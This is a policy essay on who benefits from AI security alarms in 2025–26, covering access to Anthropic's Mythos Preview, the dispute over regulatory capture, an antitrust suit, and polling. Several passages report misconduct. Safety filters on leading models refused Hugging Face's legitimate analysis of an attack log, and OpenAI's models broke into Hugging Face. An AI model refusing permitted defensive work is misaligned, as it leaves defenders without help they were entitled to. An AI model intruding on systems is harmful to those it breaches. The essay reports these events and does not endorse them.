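The best evidence on any of these advantages comes from Mosk, who studied how access to Mythos Preview affected the companies in Glasswing. The study covers the twelve launch partners and IBM, which joined in May. Mosk counted the software flaws each company disclosed every month from October 2025 to September 2026, and compared these counts with those of 267 Chinese firms that Anthropic's terms exclude.

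Mosk used difference-in-differences, a method that measures how much more the members' disclosures grew than the Chinese firms' did. The method accounts for the members having always disclosed more flaws. It assumes that disclosures in the two groups would have grown at the same rate without Mythos Preview.

The members' disclosures rose by about 120 per cent relative to those of the Chinese firms. Each member disclosed roughly 36 more flaws a month, compared with an earlier average of 29. Disclosures of high-impact flaws grew to about two and a half times their earlier level, so the extra flaws were not trivial. Software makers repaired reported flaws as quickly as before. Adding Russian firms to the comparison group did not change the result, but those firms had disclosed only ten flaws in the whole period.

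Mosk also followed the outside researchers who had no access to the model. Those who had worked only on members' software reported 57 per cent fewer flaws in it after the launch than researchers who had not worked on it. They reported about two and a half times as many in software from other companies outside China, and there was no sign that they stopped looking for flaws. The change was small for each person, at about one fewer flaw every two years among the 981 researchers who had done most of their work on members' software. Part of the decline may have begun before the launch.

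Outside reports about members' software roughly tripled, so the 57 per cent does not mean that members heard less from outsiders. Most of the growth in these reports came from people who had not been credited with a flaw in 2024. That growth also makes it harder to tell how much of the total increase came from Mythos Preview. The flaws that members are known to have found themselves rose from about 4 to 32 a month per firm, but they account for only about a third of the total increase. Members searching each other's software may have found some of the rest. Better public models and publicity about AI hacking may also have contributed.

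After the launch, the share of members' flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by about two thirds, from 1.4 per cent, relative to the Chinese firms. Mosk calls this decline "suggestive rather than established". The share fell mainly because members disclosed many more flaws that nobody was attacking. The number exploited did not clearly change. Of the flaws members disclosed each month, attackers exploited about 6.5 within three months, both before and after the launch. The extra disclosures do not seem to have helped attackers, but there is no proof yet that they prevented attacks.

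The size of the main result depends heavily on the comparison group. Chinese firms are mostly smaller than the members and disclose flaws under stricter national rules. When Mosk compared the members with 26 large firms outside China, the members' disclosures rose by only about 40 per cent. That comparison covers only the first two months after the launch, ending in May, because some of those firms might have joined Glasswing in June. Another limitation is that Anthropic chose the members. The study also counts only published flaws and does not show whether users installed the repairs.

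Even by the lower figure, members seem to have gotten a useful security tool before others did. Some of the benefit spread when outside researchers moved on to other companies' software. But restricting who could use the best model for defense still left customers of excluded companies relying on weaker tools for a while.

The study does not measure market share, because Mosk had no data on sales, prices or customers. A buyer might prefer a software supplier that has Mythos, or might be alarmed when that supplier's list of published flaws doubles. The comparison groups also did not consist of small AI companies that might compete with Anthropic. The members included Google, which competes with Anthropic, as well as a bank and a non-profit foundation.

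### The charge against Amodei

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark called the attack "perplexing" (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*). The exchange came a month before the espionage report, so the accusation predates the incidents that critics now cite to support it.

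Sacks repeated the charge as Amodei's proposals became more specific. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed legislation with five elements:

- risk assessments
- testing and auditing
- outside evaluators working inside AI companies
- limits on how fast AI can be used to improve itself
- control over the pace of frontier development

*Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reported a plan that would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and would let the government block training or releases. Sacks replied that these were "fixed costs that big labs can absorb", and that the plan would not work for the many small, customised models that businesses use.

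Amodei had already answered the general charge in August, after the investor Gavin Baker criticised Anthropic on a podcast that Sacks co-hosts. *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (Kahn, 2026) quotes his reply that Anthropic tries "very hard" to propose rules that slow frontier companies and help smaller competitors. Many of the rules it had supported exempted companies with low revenue or small training budgets, or applied only to the most capable models. Amodei also said he wanted to leave room for open-weight models while dealing with their particular risks. Sacks responded that a regulator would be "a DMV for AI" and would keep models waiting for approval, the way Americans queue at the DMV for driving licences.

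Much of this dispute therefore depends on which models a law covers. A draft bill by Anthropic that leaked to the press in October classed a model as frontier if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Training a leading model takes about 10²⁷, a hundred times that, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. In a post quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), Sacks conceded that some of the ideas "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies", but thought the bill would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley.

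A rough calculation supports Sacks on this point. A common rule of thumb estimates training operations as six times the parameters in use times the training tokens. Grogan (2026), *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, gives figures for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, that imply about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the proposed limit. It also cites a reported training cost of under $6 million for the reasoning model built on DeepSeek-V3. At a similar rate, training a model at the limit would cost less than $20 million. This leaves out salaries and failed experiments, but many start-ups could raise that much. Computing also gets cheaper, so a fixed limit covers more companies every year.

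Adding a revenue test would solve most of the problem. California's 2025 frontier AI law, which Anthropic endorsed, sets its limit ten times higher and reserves its strictest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The shutdown bill in Congress also exempts smaller companies. In the invented example, a firm just above the revenue cutoff would face the 4 per cent burden, while a start-up below it would pay nothing.

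Compliance would cost frontier companies little compared with computing. Amodei said in 2024 that models then in development would cost about $1 billion each to train, so spending $20 million on compliance would add 2 per cent to the cost of one model. Fixed costs would be hardest on mid-sized firms, which are large enough for the law to cover but too small to spread the expense.

The proposed waiting period could even help companies that trail the leaders. Mosk cites British government tests in which the best Chinese open-weight models handled hacking tasks about as well as American models released four to seven months earlier. If the leading American companies had to wait two or three months and trailing companies did not, the trailing companies could close much of that gap. But if every large company had to wait, their current ranking might stay the same.

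Safety advocates attacked the same leaked bill for being too weak. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that they argued it would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and that Anthropic promised to revise it. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the company wrote the draft because congressional offices wanted to see its published ideas as legislation. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) replies that circulating a bill means asking for what is in it. The two criticisms of the bill are compatible, because Stigler's theory predicts rules that both burden newcomers and go easy on established firms. A company that drafts its own regulation has a chance to write such rules, whatever its intentions.

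Some critics object to Anthropic setting the terms at all, and thresholds do not address that objection. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but notes that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow and is preparing to sell shares to the public. Noah (2026), writing from the left in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, wants regulation but does not want to leave its design to Anthropic and OpenAI.

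Sacks has interests too. Axios' *New AI battle* (2025) asked whether he was being hypocritical, since he and others on the White House AI team came from wealthy technology circles. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks would rather rely on product liability than on government approval. Companies would then avoid queues for approval, but rich companies can survive lawsuits more easily.

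*Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), edited by Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, sets a useful standard of proof. Someone who alleges capture should show that the industry meant to bend policy and acted to do so, and that the policy moved away from the public interest as a result. Anthropic has lobbied, but Congress has not passed its proposals, so there is no policy to judge. The evidence of intent is also thin. On the August podcast, Baker said people he trusted had told him Amodei predicted that Anthropic might one day be the world's only private company. Anthropic called this "complete and utter nonsense", and nobody has produced a recording or a named witness.

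### A lawsuit over slowing down

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow the improvement of their models so that safety work can keep up. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed within hours, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported the general direction. Amodei's call also led to a complaint on behalf of customers.

Six days later, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging that these public statements amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow exemption from antitrust law so that companies could discuss safety. Altman had said that safety work did not have to wait for an exemption.

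If the main suppliers agree to hold back better products, none of them has to spend as much to keep up with the others. Such an agreement harms customers, whereas the capture argument concerns harm to smaller competitors. A good motive is not necessarily a legal defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, although the engineers said that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings.

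The subscribers will still have to prove that the companies made an agreement, and American courts do not accept similar public statements alone as enough proof. Companies can legally lobby together, even for a law that would hurt their competitors. The Supreme Court confirmed that right in 1965, in the same coal-mining case that economists use to illustrate raising rivals' costs. The companies can therefore ask Congress to impose a waiting period, even though a private agreement to wait might be illegal. Anthropic's decision to delay training its next model by six weeks is lawful if the company made it alone.

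For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the US Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts about an exemption from antitrust law. Most of those who answered opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance seems the better choice because it would let companies share information about dangerous incidents without giving them general permission to coordinate their releases.

### What the money shows

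Anthropic's value grew greatly during these events, but it was already growing quickly. Grogan gives the first three figures in the table, and Kahn gives the last.

| Funding round | Anthropic's valuation |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | $61.5 billion |
| September 2025 | $183 billion |
| February 2026 | $380 billion |
| May 2026 | $965 billion |

Anthropic's valuation tripled in the six months before the espionage report. It rose fastest between February and May 2026, when the Pentagon labelled the company a risk and Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Investors may have seen the announcement as proof of a technical lead. Sales growth could also explain the higher valuation without any help from regulation. Kahn, citing Bloomberg, reports that Anthropic's annual revenue rate, which projects recent sales over a full year, was $47 billion in May and $65 billion by August. The August figure was more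 than seven times the rate at the end of 2025, partly because of demand for the company's programming tools.

The June order reduced Anthropic's sales, though the company has not published a figure. At May's rate, its total revenue over eighteen days would have been about $2.3 billion. The loss was presumably much smaller, because its older models stayed on sale. Revenue kept growing through the summer, so the order did no obvious lasting damage. Anthropic was still privately owned, so there was no public share price from which to judge investors' reaction that week.

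The market for language models was concentrated before the government used any emergency power against an AI company. In a survey published in December 2025, the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures estimated that Anthropic had 40 per cent of what businesses spent on language models, OpenAI 27 per cent and Google 21 per cent. Menlo is an investor in Anthropic, so its ranking deserves some caution. Economists often measure concentration by squaring each company's percentage and adding the results. These three shares alone give 2,770, and the threshold for a highly concentrated market in American merger guidelines is 1,800. To show that security measures increased concentration, a researcher would need comparable figures from before and after, and a way to separate the effect of the measures from the effects of better products and the cost of computing.

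Grogan argued in March 2026 that the leading companies were losing their advantage because open-weight models had caught up. Anthropic's later sales are evidence that its advantage was not already collapsing. Open-weight models also had not caught up in hacking. In the American government test that Mosk cites, the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 scored 21.4, less than half of Mythos Preview's score. But many customers do not need the best model, and cheap alternatives can still limit what the leaders charge for ordinary work.

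### The example of European privacy law

The European Union's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation, took effect in May 2018. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), by Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg, examined more than 27,000 websites and the outside companies that supplied them with services such as advertising and visitor statistics. A week after the law took effect, websites were using 15 per cent fewer of these suppliers for European visitors. They tended to keep the largest, so concentration among these suppliers rose by 17 per cent, and Google and Facebook gained relative to the others. Most of the change had disappeared by the end of 2018, but it lasted in advertising, the area regulators watched most closely.

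Small developers seem to have suffered more lasting harm. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen et al., 2022) estimated that the GDPR drove about a third of the apps out of Google's app store and halved the number of new ones. Some of the lost apps may have handled personal data carelessly, and removing those was part of the law's purpose, but the drop in new apps also made it less likely that a useful one would appear.

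The European privacy law gave Google and Facebook an advantage over small competitors for a time, though they had not campaigned for it with that aim. An AI law could do the same for the largest AI companies even if Amodei is sincere. But the European law applied to almost anyone who handled personal data, however small, whereas the American AI bills with revenue tests would cover only a few companies. A law with a low computing threshold and no revenue test would more closely resemble the European one, and the developers most at risk would be those just large enough to reach the threshold.

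## Who else gains, and who loses?

Besides the leading AI companies, intelligence agencies, security firms, developers of rival models, foreign governments and campaigners all gain or lose something when an AI incident becomes a matter of national security. In 2026, several of these other groups gained from alarms that others had raised.

### Security agencies

American security agencies gained authority over AI models. President Trump's June order let the NSA decide which models were capable enough to need early government testing, and in October he put the director of national intelligence in charge of his new AI task force. Woodward and Rogoyski cite reports that other leading developers have let the government approve the customers for their most advanced systems.

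Any financial gain is harder to trace. The US government publishes a total budget for its intelligence agencies but not the NSA's share. Before the summer's incidents, officials had already drafted most of the budget for the year that began in October 2026, so a large increase in response would only appear later.

An agency that has the authority to approve a model also takes the blame if it approves one and something goes wrong. The order against Fable 5 looked odd partly because officials had reportedly approved the model only days earlier.

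The agencies are also customers. On 5 June, the president directed them in a memorandum to use commercial or open-source models from several suppliers and to keep control of their own systems. Woodward and Rogoyski note that this is also their advice to countries that depend on American AI. A week after the memorandum, the Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic showed those countries why they might need that advice.

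### Cybersecurity vendors

AI announcements sent cybersecurity companies' shares down in early 2026, even though warnings about hacking ought to help companies that sell protection. On 20 February, Anthropic released an experimental tool that finds flaws in software and suggests fixes. The following Monday, CrowdStrike and Zscaler shares each fell nearly 10 per cent, according to B2B News' *Cybersecurity stocks slump on AI fears* (2026).

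The shares fell again in March, when Anthropic accidentally made public a draft announcement of Mythos. Fortune (2026) reported that the draft called the model "far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities". Digital Today attributed the fall to fear that AI companies would take customers from the security firms. In April, however, Anthropic named CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks as partners in Project Glasswing, and both companies' shares rose, according to Stocktwits' *CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Stocks Surge*.

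| Date in 2026 | News | CrowdStrike | Palo Alto Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 February | Anthropic's code scanner | Down nearly 10% | Down 3% |
| 27 March, before trading opened | Leaked Mythos draft | Down 6.0% | Down 4.6% |
| 7 April | Glasswing partnership | Up 6.2% | Up nearly 5% |

Mythos was just as dangerous in March as in April, but investors seem to have cared more about whether it would compete with the security firms or help them. Even the partnership did not settle that question. CRN's *Software, Cybersecurity Stocks Drop Despite Anthropic AI Collaboration* reports that CrowdStrike fell 7.5 per cent and Zscaler 11.4 per cent in one day.

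By the summer, warnings were helping cybersecurity stocks. The Motley Fool's *Why Palo Alto Networks Stock Zoomed Almost 7% Higher Today* (2026) partly attributed a rise on 14 July to a new warning from government agencies. In August an analyst at the investment bank Jefferies argued that AI anxiety would increase security spending over the next couple of quarters. But The Next Web's *Cybersecurity stocks hit record highs, and one analyst target lasted a morning* cautioned that the records came from one day's trading based on analysts' opinions rather than new sales.

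CrowdStrike's results are better evidence. In the quarter that ended in October, its revenue rose 28 per cent to $1.58 billion. It added subscriptions worth $419 million a year, 58 per cent more than a year before. Its shares more than doubled between January and 3 December, according to *Almost Half of the Cyberattacks CrowdStrike Tracks Are Now AI-Assisted* (Thoelcke, 2026). In August, chief executive George Kurtz told analysts that the company had seen measurable growth "ever since Mythos", according to *CrowdStrike Is ‘Cybersecurity's Infrastructure Layer’ For AI Era* (Alspach, 2026).

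Mythos cannot explain all of that growth. CrowdStrike's subscription revenue growth had accelerated for five consecutive quarters, so the acceleration began before Anthropic published its espionage report in November 2025. 24/7 Wall St.'s *CrowdStrike's Record Q3 Overshadowed by $43.9B Zscaler Deal* (2026) attributes the new subscriptions to customers who moved more of their security to CrowdStrike under a flexible licence. CrowdStrike had also agreed to buy Zscaler entirely with its own shares, so its high share price made the purchase easier.

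On 2 December Kurtz said on television that the threat environment was "probably the worst that I've seen in my career", and that AI had assisted almost half of the attacks CrowdStrike tracked in the previous month. He may be right, since his company sees many attacks. But "AI-assisted" could describe anything from a phishing email that a chatbot polished to a break-in that a model carried out alone. Kurtz also said that newly discovered software flaws had risen from 4,000 to 17,000 in a year. That is weaker evidence of danger, because the count also rises when defenders search harder, as Mosk found among Glasswing's members.

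### A Chinese model for an American victim

Hugging Face's response to the July breach gave developers of open-weight models a strong argument. The company wanted AI to read a log of more than 17,000 actions left by the intruders. It first tried leading models that run on their providers' computers, but the log was full of attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker".

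The team then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own machines. The model helped them reconstruct the attack and list the stolen credentials within hours, which they said would usually take days. The analysis also did not send the credentials outside the company's systems.

Hugging Face did not name the models that refused. Fortune (2026) reported that Hugging Face had first tried an unnamed model from a leading American AI company. The think tank ORF Middle East says that Anthropic's Fable 5 was among those that refused. If so, the government's June order may have made the refusal more likely, because the filter that Anthropic trained to get Fable 5 back on sale also blocked harmless requests more often. Platformer reports that the Trump administration had required such limits as a condition of releasing American models.

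Hugging Face wrote that its experience was not an argument against safeguards, but others soon used it to argue for open models. On 27 July the chip maker Nvidia announced the Open Secure AI Alliance, whose more than 40 initial members promised to build and share open security tools. In *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance*, Nvidia cites the breach and asks policymakers to treat open models as "defensive assets, not liabilities".

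Nvidia launched the alliance during a political fight over Chinese models. Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, had just threatened sanctions over claims that Chinese developers trained their models on the answers of American ones. OpenAI and Anthropic had reportedly lobbied for restrictions on Chinese models, though Anthropic said it did not want to ban open-weight models as a category. On 24 July companies including Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia published a letter defending open models. OpenAI later signed it too.

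Platformer calls the alliance mostly a lobbying effort. The timing seems to fit that description, but members are also contributing software. Microsoft, for example, offered a system of AI agents that look for exploitable bugs. Nvidia also has a commercial interest, because every organisation that runs its own model has to buy or rent chips.

The breach showed that defenders need a model that will read attack code, but not necessarily an open one, since a provider could relax its safeguards for customers it has checked. OpenAI did this after the breach when it added Hugging Face to its trusted-access programme. ORF Middle East replies that nobody can list the next victim in advance. A provider would therefore have to approve victims within hours, perhaps at a weekend, while making sure that none of them was an attacker posing as a victim.

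Open models also help attackers. Vinh Nguyen of the Council on Foreign Relations, who spent decades in US national security, thinks criminals will benefit first because they can use a new model immediately, while defenders have large systems to protect. He made this argument to Hendrix (2026) in *How the OpenAI-Hugging Face Hack May Affect the Geopolitics of AI Governance*.

In July, British and American government testers assessed Kimi K3, a new open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the cyberattacks in the tests. Woodward and Rogoyski report that it completed a simulated attack on a company network once in ten attempts, compared with six or seven times for the strongest closed models. In a separate test with 41 software flaws, it never managed to run code of its choice on the target, while the best closed models averaged 20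 successes.

Reading a log takes less hacking skill than breaking into a network, so an open model can be good enough for much defensive work before it is good enough for the hardest attacks. That supports Nvidia's argument for now, but the advantage will shrink as open models improve. Kimi K3 already scored 32 per cent in the second test, compared with 24 per cent for the previous best open model.

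### What Chinese developers gained

Z.ai earned no licence fee from Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2, because anyone can download the model, but it gained valuable publicity. Graham Webster, who studies Chinese technology policy at Stanford, told Hendrix that China leads in strong models that people can run without the provider approving or monitoring their use, even if American models score higher on tests. He also said the Chinese government tells other countries, especially poorer ones, that its AI will not leave them reliant on a few central providers. The worldwide shutdown of Fable 5 made that claim easier to believe.

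The Chinese developers could lose their gain, however. The United States could restrict their models, and so could China if it decided that some ability was too dangerous to share. Webster expects open releases to continue for now but "wouldn't bet on it going forever".

An American ban on Chinese models would have left Hugging Face with weaker tools during an attack, because the best open-weight models were mostly Chinese. Sherman (2026) argues in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* that a ban would have left the company with only the models that had refused to help. This slightly overstates the effect, since American and European companies also publish open-weight models. Sherman accepts that Chinese models may contain hidden flaws, and wants officials to judge the risk by how people use a model as well as where it comes from.

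### Allied governments

The June order was an unpleasant surprise for America's allies. Businesses and government users abroad lost access to Fable 5 without warning, some in the middle of a task, including customers who used it through a large cloud provider. They usually had no right to compensation. Many organisations plan for a supplier's failure, but Woodward and Rogoyski note that these plans did not cover a supplier that was working normally but had to obey a government order. France's president warned that European governments could not build on models that someone might switch off overnight.

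Woodward and Rogoyski, two researchers at the University of Surrey in England, draw a broader argument from this episode. Countries increasingly use advanced models to defend their networks, and the United States and China control about 90 per cent of the computing power behind those models. Either government can therefore cut off other countries' defenders. Attackers can still use open-weight models or open ordinary accounts under false names, so a country that lost the best defensive tools could still face attackers whose tools are nearly as good.

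The two researchers compare AI with satellite navigation. For years the United States deliberately made the civilian GPS signal less accurate, and even after it stopped, it could still deny the service in a crisis. Europe, though a longtime ally, built its own system, Galileo, because it could not fully rely on American promises. The same distrust could cost American AI companies foreign revenue, which is a growing share of their total.

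But few countries could copy the most advanced models as Europe copied GPS. The cost of training one has multiplied by about 3.5 each year since 2020, and a leading training cluster uses 25 to 35 times as much power as Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer, which uses about 5 megawatts. National projects meant to reduce dependence on America also often rely on American partners. About 70 per cent of the projects tracked by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, have a foreign partner, and four-fifths of these partners are American. Some American companies therefore gain business from other countries' fear of depending on American AI.

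As a cheaper option, Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that governments store the weights of good open models, keep enough computers to run them, and negotiate guaranteed access to the best closed models. They estimate the computers would cost from tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Hugging Face did much the same on a small scale when it ran GLM-5.2 itself.

The June order strengthened the case for national AI programmes but did not start them. Britain began the £500 million investment phase of its Sovereign AI Unit in April, before anyone had lost access. The order's direct harm was also limited, because Anthropic's older models and its competitors' models stayed available, so no ally lost advanced AI altogether. Woodward and Rogoyski themselves write that a poorer country would almost certainly get more protection from basic security than from training a model, because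 most successful break-ins still exploit ordinary failures such as unpatched software.

### Campaigners and their critics

AI safety groups gained attention from the Hugging Face breach, which they could say they had predicted. Attention can bring donations, but the field received large donations well before these incidents. In 2021, for example, Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin gave cryptocurrency worth hundreds of millions of dollars to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extinction risk.

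More attention does not always help campaigners get what they want. ControlAI wants an international ban on developing superintelligence, which would need China's agreement. If officials respond to an incident by treating China as the enemy, the ban becomes less likely. Nguyen thinks the two governments trust each other so little that only a much more damaging incident would bring them to serious talks.

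People who think AI risk is exaggerated also have interests. Some invest in companies that regulation would burden, and others have built a reputation or an audience on scepticism. Publishers sell books on both sides of the debate. *The AI Con* (2025), by Emily Bender and Alex Hanna, attacks the industry's hype, and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, warns of extinction.

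Mistaken scepticism can delay software repairs. Nguyen recalls that many security specialists dismissed Mythos as hype or marketing, then "rushed to figure out if it's real or not" and found that it was. Mistaken alarm does harm too, because it takes the same specialists away from other threats.

### Who pays?

Small organisations outside the access lists probably lose the most. Anthropic and OpenAI have approved a few hundred organisations for their most capable hacking models, and ORF Middle East reports that most developing countries have no way to join the lists. In its example, a hospital in Nairobi or Jakarta would have to defend itself with publicly available tools. Hugging Face was unusually well prepared because running large models is its business. Few hospitals own the 64 or more specialised chips that Moonshot AI recommends for Kimi K3.

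Small organisations also find it harder to hire help after an attack. Kurtz said demand for specialists who respond to attacks was so high that customers without a standing contract had to wait. The restrictions may be justified if they keep a dangerous model from criminals, but the organisations they exclude get no compensation for the extra risk.

Foreign users learned in June that their access depends on American officials. Independent researchers lost ground to companies with better tools, as Mosk found. The public loses information, since people cannot look up the NSA's threshold for a dangerous model, and in early December they did not know which cryptography Anthropic and OpenAI had weakened. Some of this secrecy protects them, but they cannot tell how much.

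### What would show intent?

An organisation can gain from an alarm without having planned it. Z.ai, for example, gained from a breach it had nothing to do with. Almost anyone who knows enough to give a useful warning also has some stake in the subject. Hugging Face raised a true alarm, and its business benefits when people trust open models. Woodward and Rogoyski, who both work at a university, recommend more support for university teaching and research.

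If a group benefits from an emergency, that is a reason to look for evidence of intent. The best evidence would be internal documents in which people discuss exaggerating a danger, or public claims that the speakers knew were false. The tobacco industry left such records. In 1969 a Brown & Williamson executive wrote that "doubt is our product", while cigarette companies were publicly disputing the evidence that smoking causes disease.

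The leaked Mythos draft is a weak test of Anthropic's sincerity. It contained the same strong claims about the model that the company later made in public, as one would expect if the company believed them. But Anthropic had written the draft for publication, so it doesn't reveal what employees said in private. The wrong attack speed in the espionage announcement looks more like a mistake than a deception, because Anthropic corrected it within a day.

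OpenAI's first account of the Hugging Face breach omitted earlier warnings to its staff. If the people who wrote it knew about those warnings, they were hiding the company's carelessness, but that would not show that OpenAI wanted the breach to cause alarm. Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that a week after the admission, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was in Washington asking for a quick release of the company's latest model. A frightening breach made that request harder to grant. California's lawsuit may reveal more, because American courts can require a company to hand over internal messages.

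The strongest evidence of a hidden motive concerns the government. The court in San Francisco found signs that the Pentagon's supply-chain label was punishment for criticism. It later doubted that officials feared sabotage, because they had kept negotiating with Anthropic. The evidence is contested, since the appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation. But both San Francisco findings rest on comparing what officials said about the danger with what they did, which is better evidence of motive than a list of who benefited.

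## Does the security argument unite or divide the political parties?

Most voters in both parties think AI is risky and want more regulation of it. They disagree more about whether the United States should slow AI development if China might not. Politicians call both AI's risks and competition with China "security" concerns, so the security argument can unite the parties on one measure and divide them on another. Some of the sharpest disputes are within the parties, especially among Republicans.

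### Two polls, each taken twice

Two pollsters, Navigator and Annenberg, have each asked Americans a question about AI regulation more than once and published the answers by party. The table shows the percentage who wanted more regulation (Navigator) or thought the government had done "too little" to regulate AI (Annenberg).

| Poll | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigator, December 2025 | 63 | 52 | 59 |
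| Navigator, October 2026 | 74 | 56 | 61 |
| Annenberg, February–March 2026 | 77 | 72 | 53 |
| Annenberg, June–July 2026 | 80 | 61 | 58 |

*Views of AI and data centers* (Russell, Smith and Cousens, 2025) reports a Navigator online survey of 1,000 registered voters, with extra interviews in some groups. The survey asked whether there should be more regulation to limit AI's "potential negative impact on society". In Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), total support for more regulation had risen from 60 to 66 per cent. Most of the increase came from Democrats, and the gap between the parties grew from 4 points to 13. Navigator's pollsters advise progressive politicians and groups, which is a reason to look for other evidence, though they published the Republican figures too.

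Party subgroups are small, so chance affects them more than the totals. If each party had about 400 respondents in each Navigator poll, the Democrats' 11-point rise is too large to be explained by chance. But the 9-point growth in the gap between the parties has a margin of error of slightly more than 9 points, so the gap may not have grown.

The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania conducted two surveys of about 1,300 adult citizens each. *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) reported the first results. The second survey came after the Mythos announcement in April and the shutdown of Fable 5 in June, but it ended on 19 July, two days before OpenAI admitted that its models had broken into Hugging Face. *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) reported that overall demand for regulation had not changed significantly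 between the surveys. The warnings that alarmed bankers and finance ministries that spring seem to have made little impression on the public.

Opposition to new data centres near people's homes rose by 12 points over the same months, to 61 per cent. Majorities in both parties were opposed, and New York and Texas paused permits for large data centres. Voters in both parties can evidently agree about AI for reasons other than security.

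The wording probably explains much of the difference between the two pollsters' results. Navigator asked about regulation in general, while Annenberg asked people to judge what "the government" had done, which some Republicans may have taken as a question about President Trump. Results also depend on how strongly a question is worded. In July the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) found that 84 per cent of Republicans and 85 per cent of Democrats saw at least some risk to society from AI. In September YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reported that 29 per cent of Republicans and 53 per cent of Democrats considered the risks "very serious". A politician could truthfully cite the first result as evidence that the parties agree, or the second as evidence that they don't.

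### Did the breach change anyone's mind?

Democrats and Republicans seem further apart on the pace of AI development after July than before it, but the two polls behind this comparison came from different organisations and used different samples and wording. In a YouGov (2026) poll that ended on 1 June, 71 per cent of Democrats and 66 per cent of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly, a gap of 5 points. In late September, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reported 76 per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans for a similar question, a gap of 22 points. The later poll, by the research centre AP-NORC, interviewed 2,140 adults and counted people who leaned towards a party as members of it. Its margins of error were 4.3 points for Democrats and 4.7 for Republicans (AP-NORC, 2026).

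Even a perfect pair of polls would not show that the breach caused a change, because other events between July and October could also have changed opinion. AI executives called for a slowdown, Trump rejected the idea, and candidates campaigned over data centres. Trump's approval among Republicans also fell by 11 points in one month, as Morris (2026) reported in *Poll*. Some of those who stopped approving of him may also have stopped calling themselves Republicans, which would change the party's average view of AI even if nobody changed their mind about it.

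Navigator asked people to choose the five issues that the president and Congress should concentrate on. The share choosing AI was 7 per cent in December 2025, 11 per cent in August, 16 per cent in September and 21 per cent in October. It rose by 4 points in the eight months to August, which included the breach and most of the first reaction to it, and by 10 points in the next two months. This timing fits the September argument over a slowdown better than it fits the breach, though news of the breach may have taken time to spread.

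Researchers can sometimes better estimate an event's effect on opinion when it happens unexpectedly during a survey, by comparing people who answered just before it with people who answered just after, when little else had changed. Annenberg's interviewers stopped two days too early to do this for OpenAI's admission.

After the summer, people were also more concerned about humans using AI to do harm (52 per cent) than about AI agents acting on their own (33 per cent), according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published at the end of September. The share expecting AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives had barely changed since March.

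### China divides voters who agree about AI

In the AP-NORC poll, similar shares of Democrats and Republicans wanted the government to give high priority to keeping AI under human control, but more Republicans than Democrats considered competition with other countries highly important. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) quotes a teacher in Utah who could not see why China's progress should decide what Americans do.

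*China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) summarises a Politico poll with a similar result. Sixty-three per cent of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but they were split over whether to slow down if the country might then fall behind. Trump's voters were especially keen to stay ahead. In a May 2026 poll of registered voters (Fox News, 2026), six in ten Democrats wanted the United States to coordinate with other countries, while six in ten Republicans wanted it to act alone.

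Fear of an accident and fear of China are both sincere security concerns, but they can therefore lead to opposite policies. People of any party who fear that a model will escape its test can support stricter testing, while those who fear losing the race to China may see the same tests as a delay that helps the enemy.

The question of which party people trust on AI has no consistent answer.

| Poll | Democrats | Republicans | Neither or no difference |
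|---|---|---|---|
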